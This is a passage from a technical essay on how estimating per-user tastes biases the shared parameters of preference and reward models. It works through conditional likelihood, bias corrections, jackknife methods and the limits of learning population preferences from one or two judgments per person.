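The Rasch model of test answers from the previous section has the same problem. The question difficulties were known there, but a testing organization usually has to estimate them. If N students answer the same T questions, the difficulties are shared parameters and the students' abilities are incidental parameters. Fitting both at once is called joint maximum likelihood. Chamberlain points out that the Rasch model is a special case of the logit model above, with a separate indicator variable for each question. With two questions, the estimated difference in difficulty therefore converges to twice the true difference as the number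 of students grows.

With more questions of nearly equal difficulty, the estimated differences converge to T/(T − 1) times the true ones. The reason is similar to the one in the ratings example. Once we know that a student answered s of T questions correctly, a correct answer to one question makes a correct answer to another less likely, much as drawing a red card makes the next card less likely to be red. This makes the gap between the student's results on easy and hard questions more variable than it would be if the answers were independent. The joint fit treats the answers as independent, each with a probability close to s/T of being correct. It therefore understates how strongly the pattern of answers responds to differences in difficulty, by a factor of (T − 1)/T, and matches the observed answers only by overestimating those differences.

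The inflation is greater when the questions vary more in difficulty. For three questions with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, the estimates converge to −1.57, 0 and 1.57, whereas the simple formula gives −1.5, 0 and 1.5.

A test with 50 similar questions would exaggerate the differences by only about 2%, which many testers could accept. With five judgments per user, the same formula gives 25%. This version of the problem would arise if all users judged the same few pairs and the developer estimated a separate reward difference for each pair. The developer could reduce the error by asking each user about more pairs, but not by recruiting more users.

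### Why the bias is of order 1/T

Arellano and Hahn (2006), in *Understanding Bias in Nonlinear Panel Models*, trace the bias to the errors in the individual estimates, which do not shrink as N grows and which contaminate the shared ones. For smooth likelihoods, they write the value to which the shared estimate converges as

true value + B/T + terms of order 1/T².

B is a constant that depends on the model and the data. In the ratings example it is −σ², and the later terms are zero.

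To see where B/T comes from, think of how maximum likelihood chooses b. It looks for the point where the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to b is zero, using the estimated taste of each user in place of the true one. An error in a user's taste changes this slope in two ways that matter:

- The same judgments determine both the error in the taste and the random part of the slope, so the two are correlated. The average of their product is of order 1/T.
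- The slope is a curved function of the taste, so it also depends on the square of the error. A squared error is never negative, and its average is roughly the variance of the estimated taste, which is again of order 1/T.

Positive and negative errors would cancel across a million users, but these products and squares generally have a nonzero average, so they do not.

*Fixed Effect Estimation of Large T Panel Data Models* (Fernández-Val and Weidner, 2018) gives the rule in a more general form, in which the bias is of the order of p/n, the number of parameters divided by the number of observations. In the running example, with 1,000 users and five judgments each, p/n is 1,001/5,000, or 0.20. Doubling the number of users leaves it at 0.20 (2,001/10,000).

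If each user has K weights instead of one taste, the ratio is about K/T. With eight weights, the median participant in Community Alignment, who made 67 comparisons, would have a ratio of 0.12, about the same as one taste estimated from eight judgments. The median PRISM participant, with 19 comparisons, would have a ratio of 0.42, which is closer to one taste estimated from two or three. The ratio alone doesn't determine the size of the bias. At T = 2 it is 0.5 in both of the earlier examples, but the estimated variance is 50% too small in one and the estimated weight on quality is 100% too large in the other. The rule also relies on an expansion around the true values, which is unreliable when T is so small that most users' estimates are infinite.

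Adding users can make the reported uncertainty more misleading, because the standard error of b shrinks as N grows but the bias does not. Fernández-Val and Weidner calculate that when the bias equals one standard error, a 95% confidence interval contains the true value only 83% of the time. Quadrupling the number of users halves the standard error, so the bias becomes two standard errors and the interval contains the true value 48% of the time. Quadrupling the number of users again reduces that rate to 2%. Arellano and Hahn show that the intervals remain wrong even if T grows in proportion to N.

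*Nonlinear Models in Panel Data* (Newey, 2007) reports a simulation of the probit model with only 100 units and eight observations each. A test that should reject the true coefficient 5% of the time rejected it 27% of the time. Greene found that the estimated standard errors were themselves too small, which is another cause of overconfidence.

### When the shared estimate survives

Some shared parameters do not have this problem. Suppose users give numerical ratings equal to a_u + b x plus noise, where x is now the quality of the response being rated. If a user rates two responses, the taste a_u cancels in the difference between the ratings, which is b(x₁ − x₂) plus noise. Least squares with a separate constant for each user uses only these differences within users. Arellano notes that this estimator is consistent for b as N grows, even when T is only 2. The errors in the estimated tastes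 enter the calculation linearly and average out.

Subtraction doesn't cancel a user's taste, a_u, when the data are choices, because the change in choice probability depends on that taste. With b = 1, a user with a_u = 0 is 23 percentage points more likely to pick the longer response at x = 1 than at x = 0. For a user with a_u = 3, the difference is only 3 points, because that user nearly always picks the longer response in both cases.

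Converting ratings into choices, as analysts often do with PRISM, can therefore introduce a bias in b that the ratings would not have had. The conversion may still be worthwhile if people use the scale in very different ways. Ratings protect against this bias when a taste only adds a constant to a user's ratings, but learning the reward features from the same data as the users' weights can remove this protection. Even in the simple case, the protection covers only b, and the estimate of the noise variance is still too small by the factor (T − 1)/T.

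Real sliders also have ends, where many ratings may pile up. Greene simulated something close to this with the tobit model, in which values below a limit are recorded as the limit. With two observations per unit and 40% to 50% of observations at the limit, the coefficient on the continuous variable averaged 0.99, but the standard deviation of the noise averaged 0.64. The true value of both was 1. This finding was unexpected and comes from simulations, not a proof. When Greene left out the observations at the limit, the coefficients came out too small, so the bias does not always exaggerate shared effects.

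In another case from Neyman and Scott, all users agree about a quantity but differ in how noisy their ratings are. Maximum likelihood is still consistent for this shared quantity under mild conditions, even though it has to estimate a separate variance for each user. However, it may be less precise than other estimators.

### Why people look more divided than they are

Noise in the individual estimates also widens the histogram of tastes, and for ratings a simple formula gives the amount. If the true averages of users' ratings have variance τ² across the population, their observed means have variance

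τ² + σ²/T.

If all users agree, τ² is zero. But if σ = 10 and each user gives five ratings, their observed means will still have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. Adding users makes the histogram of these means smoother but not narrower.

An analyst can subtract the noise, as Raj does for raters' slopes, but this works only if the noise estimate is right. Suppose users who agree perfectly give two ratings each, again with σ = 10. The observed means have a variance of 50, all of it noise. The maximum likelihood estimate of σ² is 50 instead of 100, so the analyst subtracts only 50/2 = 25. The remaining 25 makes the users appear to differ with a standard deviation of 5 points.

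Estimates from choices exaggerate disagreement even more visibly. Suppose no user has a preference about length, and each judges five pairs of equally good responses. About 6% will choose the longer response every time or the shorter one every time, and get infinite estimates. Another 31% will split four to one, which the model fits as an 80% preference for longer or shorter responses. So more than a third of users would appear to have strong preferences about length.

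With two judgments per user, fitted tastes contain even less information. If everyone sees the same two pairs, the only possible estimates are −∞, +∞ and minus the average of b x. If users see different pairs, the estimates for those who choose the longer response exactly once differ only because of the pairs. For example, with b estimated as 2, two such users with the same true taste could get estimates of −3 and +3 because one saw pairs with x = 1 and x = 2 and the other saw pairs with x = −1 and x = −2.

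Exaggerated tastes can partly offset an exaggerated shared weight when a developer averages over the population. A larger b makes each user's choices respond more sharply to quality, but extreme tastes mean that more users choose the same way regardless of quality. In Newey's probit simulations with four observations per unit, the estimated coefficient averaged 1.42 times its true value, while the estimated average effect on choice probabilities was almost exactly right. Greene found much less cancellation, with average effects in a probit model 26% and 30% too large at five observations per unit. This may be because Greene's unit constants were correlated with the variables and Newey's were not. Even a correct population average would not make the predictions for individual users correct.

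## How can the shared part be estimated without the bias?

With two judgments per user, maximum likelihood doubles the shared weight b. A developer can avoid this bias by fitting b only to the choices of users who pick the longer response exactly once. The taste a_u cancels among these users, so it doesn't have to be estimated. In the earlier example, about 731,000 of a million such users pick the longer response in the pair where it is better by one unit. The estimate is then log(731/269) = 1.00, the true value.

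This method is called conditional likelihood. Andersen proved in 1970 that its estimates are consistent as N grows with T fixed, and Chamberlain applied it to panel data in 1980. It works well for a taste like a_u but fails when users have their own weights on continuous features. Developers then need approximate corrections, which require more judgments per user.

### Conditioning on how often a user picks the longer response

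Let y_t be 1 if the user picks the longer response in pair t and 0 otherwise, and let s be the user's total number of longer choices. The probability of a particular sequence of choices is

e^(a_u s + b Σ y_t x_t) / Π (1 + e^(a_u + b x_t)).

All sequences with the same total s share the factor e^(a_u s) and the same denominator. Dividing by the combined probability of these sequences cancels both:

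P(y₁, …, y_T given s) = e^(b Σ y_t x_t) / Σ_z e^(b Σ z_t x_t),

where z runs over every sequence with s longer choices. The conditional estimate is the b that maximizes the product of these probabilities across users.

For example, suppose b = 1 and a user judges three pairs in which the longer response has quality advantages of 2, 0 and −1. If the user picks the longer response exactly once, the probability that they did so in the first pair is e² / (e² + 1 + e⁻¹) = 0.84. This probability is the same whether the user loves or hates long answers, even if people with different tastes tend to see different pairs.

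In *Profile-Score Adjustments for Incidental-Parameter Problems*, Dhaene and Jochmans (2024) simulated 500 units with two choices each and a true effect of 1. Maximum likelihood estimates averaged 2.01, and their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 8% of the time. A corrected estimator, which in this case is identical to conditional likelihood, averaged 1.01, and its intervals contained the true value 95% of the time. The correction also reduced the standard deviation of the estimates from 0.31 to 0.16.

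Schumann, Severini and Tripathi (2023), in *The role of score and information bias in panel data likelihoods*, explain why conditional likelihood can give such good intervals even when T is very small. It is a genuine likelihood, so its curvature correctly measures how much the estimate varies. The ordinary likelihood, with each taste set to its best-fitting value, lacks this property. With two judgments per user, it treats a user who chose the longer option exactly once as two independent observations, although, given s, the first choice determines the second. The usual standard error is then too small by a factor of √2, and the estimate is also biased.

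Users who always or never pick the longer response contribute nothing to the conditional estimate. If all pairs are equal in quality and T = 2, they make up half of the users with a_u = 0 and 79% of those with a_u = 2. Maximum likelihood doesn't use their judgments either. Dhaene and Jochmans cite a 1997 proof by Hahn that, in large samples, no method is more precise than the conditional one unless it makes assumptions about the distribution of tastes.

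However, the method depends on the logistic formula, and careless clicking can invalidate it. Suppose b = 1, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and every user has an attentiveness of 0.8, so that one choice in five is a coin toss. The conditional estimate then converges to 0.78 if everyone has a_u = 0 and to 0.42 if everyone has a_u = 2. The taste no longer cancels, so the estimate depends on how tastes are distributed across users.

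Conditioning also doesn't estimate a user's own reward. Cruz-Gonzalez, Fernández-Val and Weidner (2016), in *probitfe and logitfe*, note that it gives no estimates of average effects, such as how much a quality improvement would change the share of longer choices. Hughes (2022), in *Estimating Nonlinear Network Data Models with Fixed Effects*, adds that conditioning can't be used to answer counterfactual questions. A developer can insert the conditional estimate of b into each user's likelihood and then estimate a_u, for instance with Firth's penalty. This removes the error that b causes in the trade-off −a_u/b, but the estimate of a_u still relies on only T judgments.

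### When the personal weight multiplies a continuous feature

The user's taste for length, a_u, canceled because length counted as 1 in every pair. Suppose the developer instead measures the length difference d_t in words, so that the user picks the longer response with probability logistic(a_u d_t + b x_t). Canceling a_u now requires conditioning on Σ y_t d_t, the sum of the length differences over the pairs where the user picked the longer response.

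If a user judges three pairs with length differences of 31, 47 and 92 words, the eight possible sequences of choices give eight different totals (0, 31, 47, 78, 92, 123, 139 and 170). A total of 78, for example, occurs only if the user picked the longer response in the first two pairs and the shorter one in the third. Given the total, the observed choices therefore have probability 1 for every value of b. The conditional likelihood is flat, and adding more users of this kind would provide no information about b.

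The same thing happens with any continuous feature that has a user-specific weight. Two different sequences y and z have the same total only if Σ (y_t − z_t) d_t = 0, where each coefficient y_t − z_t is −1, 0 or 1 and at least one is not zero. If the differences d_t are continuously distributed, this equation holds with probability zero. Text embeddings represent a response as a list of continuous numbers, so the totals would have to match on every number at once. Features whose weights all users share, such as x, can be continuous without causing this problem.

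Discrete features are not enough to avoid the problem when users have many weights. If the feature differences in a user's T pairs are linearly independent, their weighted total determines all the choices, whether the features are discrete or continuous. With eight features, this can happen for any T up to eight.

Comparing several responses to one prompt does not help either. If a user compares responses A, B and C in all three pairs, only two distinct sequences have the same total, the circular sequence A over B over C over A and its reverse. Both are equally probable for every b, because the quality differences also cancel around the circle.

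Other exact methods fail for the same reason. To estimate b without assumptions about tastes, one would look for a function m of a user's choices that averages zero at the true b, whatever the user's taste. This average is proportional to

Σ_y m(y) e^(b Σ y_t x_t) e^(a_u Σ y_t d_t).

If the totals Σ y_t d_t all differ, this is a sum of exponentials in a_u with different rates. Such a sum is zero for every a_u only if each coefficient is zero, so the only function m(y) that works is zero for every sequence and contains no information.

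A better choice of pairs can restore the information. If a developer shows a user two pairs with the same difference in length but different quality advantages, the user's taste for length cancels again and the original two-pair formula applies. Matching pairs this way is feasible for length but would be hard for eight features of free text. Fernández-Val and Weidner recommend an estimator that is consistent for fixed T where one exists. Otherwise, they suggest bounding the parameter if T is small, or using an approximation that improves as T grows.

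### Subtracting an estimate of the bias

The simplest approximation starts from the expansion in the previous section, in which the maximum likelihood estimate converges to the true value plus B/T plus smaller terms. An analytic correction, of the kind Hahn and Newey developed in 2004, estimates B from the fitted model and subtracts it:

corrected b = b̂ − B̂/T.

Arellano and Hahn give a general formula for B. Return to the version of the running example in which length counts as 1, and let p_t be the fitted probability that a user picks the longer response in pair t. Write ω_t = p_t(1 − p_t), and let x̄_u be the user's average quality advantage, weighted by ω_t. The general formula then reduces to

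B̂/T = ½ Σ_u [Σ_t ω_t(2p_t − 1)(x_t − x̄_u) / Σ_t ω_t] / Σ_u Σ_t ω_t(x_t − x̄_u)².

When b is positive, pairs with a higher x_t also have a higher p_t. The numerator is then positive, so the correction lowers the estimate.

In the ratings example, B is −σ², so the correction multiplies the estimated variance by (T + 1)/T. If the true variance is 100, the correction raises the estimate from 50 to 75 with two ratings per user, and from 80 to 96 with five. Arellano and Hahn show that the remaining error is −σ²/T². It arises because the estimate of B uses the biased variance. Recalculating B from the corrected variance, and repeating this until the result stops changing, removes the error completely.

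With choices, the correction can overshoot. For two judgments per user with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the corrected estimate converges to 2b − sinh(b). When the true b is 1, this is 0.82, much closer than the uncorrected value of 2. When the true b is 2, it is 0.37, which is nearly as far off as the uncorrected value of 4. When the true b is 3, it is −4.0, so the corrected model would give higher-quality responses lower scores. The overshoot occurs because the uncorrected estimate b̂ converges to 2b, which makes the fitted probabilities too extreme, and the estimated bias grows roughly exponentially with b̂. An analytic correction can be computed at T = 2, but it is unsafe if pairs differ a lot in quality.

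### Correcting the equation that determines b

Instead of correcting b̂ afterward, a developer can correct the equation that produces it. Maximum likelihood sets the profile score to zero. This is the slope of the log-likelihood in b, with each user's taste at its best-fitting value â_u(b):

s(b) = Σ_u Σ_t x_t [y_t − logistic(â_u(b) + b x_t)].

At the true b, this slope should average zero. It doesn't, because the same judgments determine both the tastes and the slope. Dhaene and Jochmans calculate the average and subtract it. For a trial value of b, the steps are:

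1. Fit each user's taste, â_u(b).
2. List all 2ᵀ possible sequences of choices, which is 32 for T = 5, and calculate how probable each would be if b and â_u(b) were the true values.
3. Refit the taste for each sequence and calculate the score it would produce.
4. Average these scores using the probabilities from step 2, and subtract the average from the user's actual score.

The corrected estimate is the b at which the adjusted scores sum to zero. For larger T, simulation can replace the full list.

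In the ratings example, a single adjustment gives exactly the right variance because the bias of the score does not depend on anyone's true average. With choices, the bias depends on users' tastes, which have to be estimated, so one adjustment leaves some error. Repeating the adjustment reduces it. With T = 2, b = 1, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the estimate of b converges to 2.00 without an adjustment, 1.32 after one, 1.13 after two and 1.06 after three. Dhaene and Jochmans prove that, with two choices per user, repeating the adjustment indefinitely leads to the conditional likelihood estimate.

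Score adjustment also works reasonably well in some models, such as probit, where no conditional likelihood can remove the tastes. Dhaene and Jochmans simulated 500 units with two probit choices each and a true effect of 1. The maximum likelihood estimate averaged 2.07, and the fully adjusted estimate averaged 1.08. The 95% intervals contained the true effect 93% of the time with full adjustment, compared with 0.1% for maximum likelihood.

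Simulation can also cancel the bias. In *Indirect Inference for Nonlinear Panel Models with Fixed Effects*, Chen (2022) generates artificial choices from the estimated tastes and a trial value of b, then fits them by maximum likelihood. The corrected estimate is the trial value for which the artificial data give the same estimate as the real data. If both estimates have the same bias, it cancels. In the running example with two judgments per user, it cancels exactly, because maximum likelihood doubles b whatever the tastes are. In general, the estimated tastes have to be good enough to reproduce the bias.

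### Refitting on some of the judgments

The jackknife compares estimates based on different numbers of judgments per user and uses the difference to infer how large the bias is, so it doesn't require a formula for the bias.

Hahn and Newey's leave-one-out version drops one judgment from every user and refits the model, once for each of the T positions. If b̄₍₋₁₎ is the average of these T estimates, the corrected estimate is

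T b̂ − (T − 1) b̄₍₋₁₎.

Dhaene and Jochmans proposed the split-panel jackknife in 2015. It divides each user's judgments into two halves and fits the model to all users' first halves, then to all users' second halves. If b̄₍half₎ is the average of the two estimates, the corrected estimate is

2b̂ − b̄₍half₎.

To see what these formulas remove, write the bias at T judgments as B/T + C/T². At T/2 judgments, it is 2B/T + 4C/T². The bias of the split-panel estimate is therefore

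2(B/T + C/T²) − (2B/T + 4C/T²) = −2C/T².

The 1/T term disappears, but the 1/T² term doubles and changes sign. The same calculation for leave-one-out gives −C/(T(T − 1)), which also has the opposite sign but is only slightly larger in magnitude than the original term.

In the ratings example, the estimated variance converges to σ²(1 − 1/T), so C is zero and both jackknives are exact. With ten ratings per user and σ² = 100, the full data give 90 and the halves give 80, so the split-panel estimate is 2 × 90 − 80 = 100, the true variance. The standard deviation is a curved function of the variance, so its C is not zero. Its estimates converge to 9.49 with ten ratings and 8.94 with five, which gives a split-panel estimate of 10.03. The true value is 10, so the correction turns an estimate that was too low into one that is slightly too high.

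For choices, the corrections are easy to compare when the pairs differ little in quality, because maximum likelihood then converges to T/(T − 1) times the true b. Substituting this limit into the two jackknife formulas gives 1 − 1/((T − 1)(T − 2)) times b for leave-one-out and 1 − 2/((T − 1)(T − 2)) times b for the split panel. One round of score adjustment gives T²/(T² − 1) times b.

| Judgments per user (T) | Maximum likelihood | Score adjusted once | Leave-one-out | Split-panel |
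|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.33 | undefined | undefined |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.13 | 0.50 | undefined |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.20 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

A correct method would give 1.00 in every row, as conditional likelihood does. Leave-one-out needs at least three judgments per user, because with only one left, the tastes can fit every choice perfectly whatever the value of b. At T = 3 it changes the error from +50% to −50%, which is no smaller, so it starts to help only at T = 4. The split panel needs four judgments, at which point it changes the error from +33% to −33%, and it starts to help at T = 6. Score adjustment already helps at T = 2. The analytic correction is exact in this special case, but that is misleading, because it overshot badly when quality differences were larger.

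The jackknives' limits also change when quality varies more. With b = 1 and three pairs at x = −1, 0 and 1, maximum likelihood converges to 1.57 and the leave-one-out jackknife to 0.71. Greene's simulated averages from the previous section, 1.38, 1.16 and 1.07 for 5, 10 and 20 observations per unit, allow a rough check at larger T. With these averages, the split-panel formula gives 2 × 1.16 − 1.38 = 0.94 at T = 10 and 0.98 at T = 20.

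Fitting thirds as well as halves also removes the 1/T² term. The corrected estimate is three times the full estimate, minus three times the average from the halves, plus the average from the thirds. In the table's special case, it converges to 1.10 at T = 6, no better than the split panel, but to 1.006 at T = 12, where the split panel gives 0.98.

### What the corrections cost in precision

In large samples, subtracting one noisy estimate from another in this way adds almost no noise. To a first approximation, the error in each estimate of b is its bias plus an average of random contributions from the judgments. Averaging the estimates from the two halves gives the same random part as the full estimate, so 2b̂ − b̄₍half₎ has that random part too.

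The methods do differ in the smaller terms of their variance. Hahn, Hughes and colleagues (2024) show in *Efficient Bias Correction for Cross-section and Panel Data* that, for independent observations, leave-one-out has the same variance as analytic and bootstrap corrections even at the next level of approximation, while the corresponding term for the split panel is twice as large. They therefore prefer leave-one-out in this case, but prefer the split panel when a user's judgments depend on one another, because leave-one-out is then no longer valid.

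Judgments in preference data are likely to depend on each other. Several often come from one conversation, and in PRISM each later turn shows responses from the model that the participant rated highest, so earlier judgments influence which pairs appear later. This also violates an assumption behind the conditional likelihood formula above. It makes sense to keep whole conversations together when dividing the data. The split panel also assumes that both halves are alike, so a developer should not put all the controversial topics in one half.

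Higgins (2026), in *Jackknife Inference for Fixed Effects Models*, uses the split-panel estimates to construct confidence intervals without a separate formula for the variance. The difference between the two halves indicates how noisy they are. If b̂₁ and b̂₂ are the estimates from the halves, the interval is

2b̂ − ½(b̂₁ + b̂₂) ± c × ½|b̂₁ − b̂₂|.

For a 95% interval, c is 12.7, the critical value of the t-distribution with one degree of freedom. It is this large because a single difference measures the noise only crudely. Dividing the units into groups and comparing the groups' estimates as well reduces c.

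Higgins tested the intervals on a linear model with feedback, in which the previous outcome determines the current value of the explanatory variable. The table shows the results for 100 units with ten observations each and a true coefficient of 0.5.

| Method | Average error | Intervals containing the true value | Average interval length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected least squares | −0.170 | 41% | 0.30 |
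| Two halves of each unit's observations | 0.015 | 95% | 2.12 |
| The same, plus two groups of units | 0.015 | 95% | 0.70 |
| The same, plus five groups of units | 0.015 | 93% | 0.42 |

The correction removed most of the bias and raised the standard deviation of the estimate only modestly, from 0.079 to 0.096. However, intervals computed from only the two halves are too wide to be useful. An analytic correction did worse because it depended on a tuning parameter. Three settings gave intervals that contained the true value 90%, 75% and 40% of the time. These results are for a linear model, so they show how the intervals behave but not how accurate they would be for binary choices.

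With very many users, even a small remaining bias can make an interval wrong. Higgins uses theory in which N and T grow in proportion. Schumann and colleagues give N/T³ approaching zero as a condition under which estimates from a corrected score are properly centered. With the median number of comparisons as T, this ratio is about 0.2 for PRISM and 0.01 for Community Alignment. For a million users with five judgments each, it is 8,000. The condition describes a limit and sets no threshold, but 8,000 is clearly far from zero. Scaling up the two-choice simulation by Dhaene and Jochmans suggests that a million users would give a standard error of about 0.004 or less. The split panel's remaining error of 0.03 at T = 10 would then be at least seven standard errors.

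### Several weights per user

In principle, the approximate corrections extend to users with K weights. Arellano and Hahn state that their analysis applies to several individual effects per unit, and Dhaene and Jochmans define their score adjustment for any fixed number of such effects. Both corrections allow the personal weights to multiply continuous features, a case that conditional likelihood cannot handle.

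The number of judgments needed is much higher, though. If personal weights can fit a user's choices perfectly, that user provides no information about b. When T is no larger than K and the feature differences are linearly independent, the weights can fit every user perfectly, so no correction can help. With eight features and ten judgments, they can still perfectly fit nearly every user who chooses at random.

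The split panel is demanding because each half needs enough judgments for its own fit. With 20 judgments per user and eight features, each half has only ten judgments, so nearly all users would drop out of the half-panel fits. The median participant in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons, or about 33 per half. If those 33 were independent, only about 0.1% of random choosers would have a perfect fit, although the share would be higher for users with strong tastes. Leave-one-out removes far fewer judgments from each fit, but it requires the judgments to be independent.

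If separation is rare, the leading bias is roughly proportional to K/T, and the error that remains after a first correction should be roughly proportional to (K/T)². With eight weights, (K/T)² is about 0.01 for a typical Community Alignment participant, who gives 67 judgments, and 0.18 for a typical PRISM participant, who gives 19. These values are orders of magnitude, not predicted errors, but they suggest that a correction could work well for the typical Community Alignment participant and poorly for the typical PRISM participant.

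One established approach uses an estimating equation in which small errors in the personal parameters have no first-order effect. In *A Neyman-Orthogonalization Approach to the Incidental-Parameter Problem*, Bonhomme, Jochmans and Weidner (2024) point out that this is not enough when the data determine those parameters so badly that the errors are large, and they develop equations that also cancel higher-order effects. No such equation can restore information about b when every user's choices have a perfect fit.

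### Refitting a large reward model

Refitting takes little compute in the running example, but it may take far more for a reward model with billions of parameters. Leave-one-out requires T + 1 fits. Each of the T extra fits omits one judgment per user, so together they process T − 1 times as much data as ordinary training. With ten judgments per user, leave-one-out therefore takes about as much compute as ten training runs, including the full fit. The split panel requires three fits, one on all the data and one on each half, which take about as much compute as two training runs. Chen points out that the compute rises quickly if one also bootstraps the standard errors, since 500 bootstrap samples require 1,500 fits.

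Training also adds noise, because two runs on the same data usually give slightly different models when their random starting values and order of examples differ. The averaging argument about noise does not cover this, since each run adds its own independent error. If this error has a standard deviation of τ in every fit, it adds noise with a standard deviation of about 2.1τ to the split-panel estimate. For leave-one-out at T = 10, the figure is about 10.4τ, because the formula multiplies the full estimate by ten. Starting all the fits from the same saved model and using the same random seed may reduce this noise.

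A developer can avoid most of the computation by freezing the reward features and refitting only the weights. Each fit is then a logistic regression on stored numbers, and even a thousand fits may be practical. The correction then applies to the shared weights but not to any error in the features. If the developer also retrains the features, averaging weights across fits makes no sense, because feature 3 in one model may have no counterpart in another. The jackknife formula would instead have to combine the models' predicted reward differences for the same pair of responses. The theory also assumes that each fit reaches the maximum of its likelihood, so early stopping or a strong penalty on large weights could change the bias in ways that these formulas do not remove.

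## What can be learned about a population whose members each answer once or twice?

To correct the shared weight b, a developer needs to know which judgments came from the same user, and most corrections also need several judgments per user. Many datasets have neither user labels nor repeated judgments. LM Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in January 2024, or fewer than three per user on average (Aiyer and Shao, 2026, *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*). That is too few to estimate an individual taste a_u. A developer who only wants to know the average taste, or how widely tastes vary, can get a better estimate by adding users, up to a limit set by T.

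### One anonymous judgment each

Suppose each person judges one pair of equally good responses that differ in length. In one population, everyone has a taste for length of 0.10. In another, 70% of people have a taste of 1 and pick the longer response with probability 0.73, while 30% have a taste of −3 and pick it with probability 0.05. The share who pick the longer response is 53% in both populations, since 0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.53, but the average taste is 0.10 in the first and −0.20 in the second. A developer who wants the response with the higher average reward should therefore pick the longer one for the first population and the shorter one for the second, but could not tell the two populations apart even with a billion such judgments.

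*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. If everyone's rewards are multiplied by 100 and enough indifferent people are added that the original members make up only 1% of the population, the average reward of each response stays the same, but 99% of the judgments are now coin tosses. Larger multipliers, with correspondingly more indifferent people, bring the data arbitrarily close to pure coin tossing, whichever response has the higher average. So no algorithm can guarantee to rank the responses correctly even slightly more often than chance from a number of judgments that depends only on the average rewards. The theorem covers two or more responses, two or more types of user, and any choice probability that changes continuously with the reward difference. It assumes that nobody knows who made which judgment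 and that tastes can be arbitrarily strong.

A sensible rule for combining people's rewards should give the same ranking if we add 10 to all of one person's rewards, since this doesn't affect anyone's choices. Shirali and colleagues show that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums have this property, which is a reason to learn the average, the weighted sum with equal weights. Maximizing the reward of the worst-off person, for instance, can give a different ranking after the addition. One weakness of the average is that a taste of −3 may reflect strong feelings or just unusually consistent choices.

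The standard single reward model, fitted to pooled judgments, ranks responses by Borda count, which is the probability that a random person prefers the response to a random alternative. The ranking therefore depends on which alternatives the developer showed. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for the answer options in 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. For 20% of the questions, they could change the Borda ranking just by changing how often each option appeared as an alternative.

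One judgment per person also doesn't determine the shared weight b. Suppose nobody has a taste for length and b = 1, so the longer response wins with probability logistic(x). Now suppose b = 2 and tastes a have the bell-shaped density 1/(2π cosh(a/2)), with mean zero and standard deviation 3.14. Averaging logistic(a + 2x) over this density also gives exactly logistic(x). Single judgments therefore can't distinguish a population with no taste for length from one whose members differ widely in their taste for length and care twice as much about quality, even if the pairs cover every value of x.

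A developer can estimate how strength of preference varies across a population by assuming a shape for its distribution. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) assumes a lognormal or gamma distribution and learns its parameters from single judgments, without knowing who made them. For any one pair of responses, every such distribution can match the observed share of judgments favoring each response, given a suitable reward difference, so the result depends heavily on the assumed shape. Both distributions also allow only positive strengths, so they can't represent people who want opposite things. The method improved aggregate performance by 11.2 points on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, which is a reason to train with it but doesn't test whether the learned distribution is right.

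Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion under stronger assumptions in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*. They assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, that every weight vector has length 1, and that the developer can present pairs of responses that differ in any direction. If the directions are random, one judgment per person is enough to estimate the average weight vector. The estimate is a known constant times the average of the difference vectors, each pointing toward the chosen response. The number of people required grows in proportion to the number of features.

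This doesn't contradict Shirali and colleagues, because fixing the length of the weight vectors rules out a minority with much stronger tastes than everyone else. Even under this demanding assumption, one judgment per person doesn't reveal how much people disagree. If half the population wants exactly the opposite of what the other half wants, every pair of options splits 50:50, whatever the two halves disagree about.

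### A second judgment from the same person

The two populations at the start of this section are easy to tell apart if each person judges the equal-quality pair twice, independently.

| | Longer twice | Once each | Shorter twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a taste of 0.10 | 28% | 50% | 22% |
| 70% have 1 and 30% have −3 | 37% | 30% | 32% |

People in the divided population agree with themselves more often. If p_u is the probability that user u picks the longer response, the share of users who pick it twice is the average of p_u². Subtracting the square of the overall share of longer picks gives the variance of p_u. This is 0.375 − 0.277 = 0.098 in the divided population, a standard deviation of 0.31, and zero in the uniform population.

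Shirali and colleagues train a model on two judgments by the same person, usually about different pairs, to predict how likely one person is to make both choices. They then enter the same pair twice into the model, so nobody has to judge the same pair twice. To convert the variance of the choice probabilities into a variance V of reward differences, they divide it by the squared slope of the logistic curve at the average reward difference m.

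They use V to correct direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on people's choices without first fitting a separate reward model. Ordinary DPO treats the share of people who prefer a response as logistic(m). The corrected version uses

logistic(m) + ½ logistic″(m) V,

where logistic″ is the second derivative, which measures how the curve bends. Shirali and colleagues call this a first-order correction.

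They tested it in a small simulation with 40 possible prompts, 40 responses and three equally common types of user, two of which wanted responses on opposite sides of what the third wanted. The best policy favored the two outer positions, but DPO favored the middle. The corrected version also favored the outer positions, and did so more clearly when the correction was twice the theoretically recommended strength.

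The correction can also make the estimate worse. In the population with tastes of 1 and −3, the true variance is 3.36. Even if the developer knows this number exactly, the value of m that matches a 53% share is 0.50, which is further from the true average of −0.20 than the uncorrected estimate of 0.10. This happens because the minority feels much more strongly than the majority, and the variance doesn't show which side has the stronger feelings. The simulation suited the method better because its types were spread evenly around the middle.

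### Why direct methods discard disagreement

Suppose the developer has much richer data, with one judgment on every pair of responses from each of n equally common types of user. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that all n pick response A rather than all picking B equal the sum of their reward differences, which is n times the average difference the developer wants. Shirali and colleagues use this to build a version of DPO that converges to the best policy for the average reward as the data grow.

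The method uses only unanimous judgments. If all types are nearly indifferent, three types all agree about 25% of the time, and ten all agree about 0.2% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any consistent loss function that depends on the responses only through the probabilities the trained and original models give them has to ignore every pair on which the types disagree.

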